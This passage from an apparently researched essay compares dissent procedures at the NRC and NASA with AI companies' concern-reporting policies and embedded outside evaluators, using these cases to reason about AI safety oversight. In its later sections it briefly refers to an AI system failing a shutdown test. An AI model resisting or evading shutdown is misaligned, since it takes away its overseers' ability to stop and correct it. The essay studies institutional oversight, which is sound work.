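The panel only makes recommendations. The decision normally belongs to the director of the office that produced the disputed document, or to a deputy, who must give the objector written reasons. This is a weak point, because even when an independent panel agrees with the objector, the objector still has to persuade the head of the office the panel thinks is wrong. But that director can make a correction, and would find it awkward to reject a critical report without a good explanation.

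An employee who disagrees with the decision has 15 business days to appeal. Contractors can't appeal. The appeal goes to the executive director for operations, who runs most of the agency's staff, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. The official who made the first decision must respond in writing to the points in dispute. The appeal doesn't require a new panel, and its result is final. The objector must carry out any work that follows from it, even if they still disagree.

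Objectors can ask the NRC to publish the file, but managers decide whether to publish it and what to remove. An objector who thinks someone has punished them for filing takes that complaint to the inspector general, a grievance procedure or another body, not to the panel. A supervisor can continue an unrelated disciplinary case against someone who has filed.

### Does it change decisions?

NRC staff rarely use the programme. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004; it had issued 24 decisions, and one objector had withdrawn. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports a combined total of about ten or fewer differing professional opinions and non-concurrences a year, while the agency makes thousands of decisions.

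These figures count decisions on objections, whether or not they changed the agency's position. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, gathered more than 400 concerns about the two procedures and checked them against the agency's tracking systems. The tracking data confirmed that cases were slow but did not cover the other concerns, such as the independence and quality of reviews.

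Harrison also reported that interviewees widely agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff should have a formal way to disagree and get a response. That is a good reason to have them, but it also means the agency could consider the programme a success without knowing whether it had made any plant safer.

In a survey, seven of nine objectors told the NRC that the process had added value to the final decision. This is the closest thing to a measure of the process's influence, but the process can add value by improving the reasons for a decision without changing the conclusion.

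### What happened to the people who filed

In the same survey, all nine respondents said that NRC management had heard their views, eight said they had been treated fairly, and six had received an award. But the agency had sent the survey only to the 12 objectors who still worked there, so it missed anyone who had left unhappy.

An internal study in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) found that some people who had filed differing professional opinions believed they had been moved to another job, left out of work or given worse appraisals as a result. The NRC blacked out the percentages to protect their anonymity.

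David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety critic who had requested the study, obtained an uncensored page. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that the percentages on the page suggested nine people had answered the first survey, in 2013. Everyone who answered a second survey in 2016 reported a negative consequence, but Lochbaum acknowledged that "everyone" might have been one person. The nine from 2013 may well be the nine whose praise the NRC published in 2014. Both sets of answers could be honest, since a panel can treat an objector fairly while the objector's supervisor does not.

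Figures for what appears to be the non-concurrence procedure are much worse. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports that three quarters of those surveyed said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and a quarter said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% thought anyone had fully considered their views. Non-concurrence may cause more friction because it holds up a document that colleagues are trying to finish, although the survey doesn't establish this.

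The inspector general looked into some of the complaints about appraisals in 2010. Several people had received lower scores in the period right after they filed a non-concurrence, but the inspector general could not show that the filing was the reason.

Many employees who have never used either procedure are wary of them. In a 1994 survey, some called filing "suicidal to your career" and expected to be labelled troublemakers. By 2015, about 15% of staff said they would not use the procedures, most of them because they feared negative consequences. The share who said it was safe to speak up at the NRC had risen from 45% in 1998 to 77%, but it had hardly changed since 2009. The surveys can't show how much of the rise was due to the procedures.

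Formal complaints are no better as a guide. The internal study found what appeared to be five reports of reprisal in three years, but that count is unreliable because nobody kept a central record, the same complaint could appear more than once, and employees who fear reprisal may also be afraid to report it.

Harrison concluded that a "lack of interpersonal skills" was a root cause of many of the programme's biggest problems, and recommended more training and someone like an ombudsman, who helps people resolve disputes informally. This comes close to recasting complaints about the programme as interpersonal problems. Objectors mainly worried that the procedures didn't work well, while the officials who decided cases mainly worried about the staff time they took. Better interpersonal skills would help an objector whose colleagues have stopped speaking to them, but would not make the deciding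 official more independent. Harrison also recommended technical changes, including a team of respected experts to assess each new case.

### Delay and weak claims

Under the 2023 directive, the NRC aimed to decide a differing professional opinion within 135 business days, or about six months. An appeal could take another 77 business days. The agency often took longer, and the disputed position normally stayed in force in the meantime. Managers could act sooner, but only if they recognised that an objection might involve an immediate danger. If an AI company released a new model every three months, it could release two more before deciding an objection on this schedule.

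In March 2026 the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days. It now ranks each objection by importance to safety, checks whether it has dealt with the issue before, and frees the assigned staff from other work. Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many past objections were "not all that safety significant" and that the changes would not make reviews less thorough.

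Two trials of the new approach took an average of 7.5 business days. Both were non-concurrences, which had previously taken 59 days, so they are weak evidence of how a panel will handle a complicated differing professional opinion. They also measured speed but not whether the answers were right. Under the old rules, the panel alone had 75 business days, which left time for new calculations or advice from a national laboratory. Four weeks may be plenty of time to resolve an objection about a misread table but too short to resolve one about a disputed model of how a reactor vessel ages.

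The reform also came from outside pressure to license reactors faster. An executive order and a 2024 law, the ADVANCE Act, pushed the NRC towards efficiency, and the law required it to keep delays in proportion to the safety importance of an objection. That principle is sensible, but it makes the first ranking of an objection's importance critical. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, senators asked the agency to explain its wider rewriting of nuclear rules and to hand over non-concurrences.

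Any screen saves time at the risk of missing hazards. For example, an organisation might receive 100 objections a year, of which 10 are correct. If its screen lets through 9 of the correct ones and 18 of the 90 mistaken ones, it needs 27 panels instead of 100, but one real hazard gets no panel. Barring repeated issues makes this worse if the first review was mistaken, because the next person to notice the hazard needs new evidence to reopen it.

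The NRC's problem is that each case takes a lot of work. It gets ten or fewer a year, so it does not seem to be overwhelmed by weak claims. The low number may mean that managers settle most disagreements informally, as the agency believes, or that people are reluctant to file.

### NASA's separate line of authority

After the loss of Columbia, the accident board recommended that NASA set up an engineering authority to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now divides authority in roughly this way. Programme managers handle budgets and schedules, while technical authorities for engineering, safety and health report through their own chains. A manager who wants an exception to a technical requirement needs the relevant authority's approval. When a decision leaves people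 at risk, the technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, and those who will bear it, or their representatives, must consent.

NASA's *Space Flight Program and Project Management Requirements* also lets staff formally dissent. A team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a higher-level review. If there is time, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can keep appealing up to NASA's administrator. Writing down the agreed facts is especially useful. If the engineers and managers had done this before Challenger's launch, someone might have asked about the flights missing from the charts.

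The system worked much as intended in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off part of its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them out and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though one safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin had judged the risk correctly. Everyone involved knew about the objection and argued about the risk from the foam. Both objectors were very senior, however, so the case is weaker evidence of what would happen to a junior engineer.

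Later evidence about the dissent path is thin and mixed. In the comparison of other organisations that Harrison used, NASA offered an ombudsman and a way to object anonymously, but it measured performance only through questions in safety culture surveys. Accounts conflict on how the teams handled disagreement over Starliner, and one interviewee saw no clear path for resolving it. NASA had written such a path for its own staff many years earlier, but Starliner also involved Boeing, and a written procedure is little use to people who don't know about it or don't think it covers their dispute.

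### What AI companies promise

The published policies of the leading AI companies are closer to ordinary compliance rules than to the NRC's programme. OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which covers catastrophic risks, directs employees to that policy if they think the company is breaking the framework or carrying it out badly. Anthropic included a reporting process in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more capable. Google's general *Code of Conduct* applies to Google DeepMind's staff.

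| Company | What employees can report | Who receives the report | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breaches of law or company policy, and concerns about how it applies its framework | Internal channels, including an anonymous hotline | To track and investigate reports about the framework, and correct confirmed breaches |
| Anthropic | Possible breaches of its scaling policy | The responsible scaling officer, or a director if the report is about that officer | To track and investigate reports, correct confirmed breaches and update the board on serious ones |
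| Google DeepMind | Possible breaches of Google's code, its policies or the law | A manager, the personnel department, or ethics and compliance staff | Not to retaliate |

These policies are useful when a company has broken a clear rule, such as a failure limit it promised in its framework, but less useful for a technical disagreement. In the shutdown example, a compliance officer could reasonably find that nobody had broken a rule, but that would not settle how often the system fails.

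None of the policies gives the objector a right to a reasoned technical decision from an independent panel. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates, but these don't fill the gap because a company can simply report that its investigation continues.

Companies could add the missing step fairly cheaply. A policy might require someone who did not work on the model to answer any written safety objection within ten working days, before release if possible, and let the objector appeal to a board committee. An AI company would probably receive many more objections per employee than the NRC does, because its staff disagree about a fast-moving technology with few settled standards. It would therefore need a way to sort them.

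### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators are the newest addition. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a specific area of work.

Anthropic and OpenAI can't simply suppress an unfavourable report, but both keep some control over publication. Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Some redaction is necessary, because attackers might otherwise learn from a report how to get round a safeguard. A delay matters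 more when a model is about to come out, since a warning published after release can't affect the decision to release the model.

It is less clear whether employees may take objections to these evaluators. METR's staff at Anthropic are well placed to hear about disagreements, and an evaluator who learns of a failed shutdown test could look into it. But their job is to assess the company's risks, not to rule on individual objections, and an objection at OpenAI might fall outside every assessor's agreed area. OpenAI employees also have reason to be cautious after the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR. SB 53 doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. Written permission to discuss safety concerns with a named evaluator would remove much of the doubt.

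Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR depends on an agreement with the company it assesses. Evaluators who want the agreement renewed may soften their criticism without anyone asking them to. Like bank examiners, they can also start to see a company's problems the way its staff do after sharing an office with them for months. METR's work at both companies may make it less dependent on either.

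In early December 2026, both arrangements were less than two months old, so it was too soon to know whether either would change a release decision or make employees more willing to object. It would be easier to tell if the companies published how many objections reach an evaluator, how many get a technical answer before release, and how many lead to a change.
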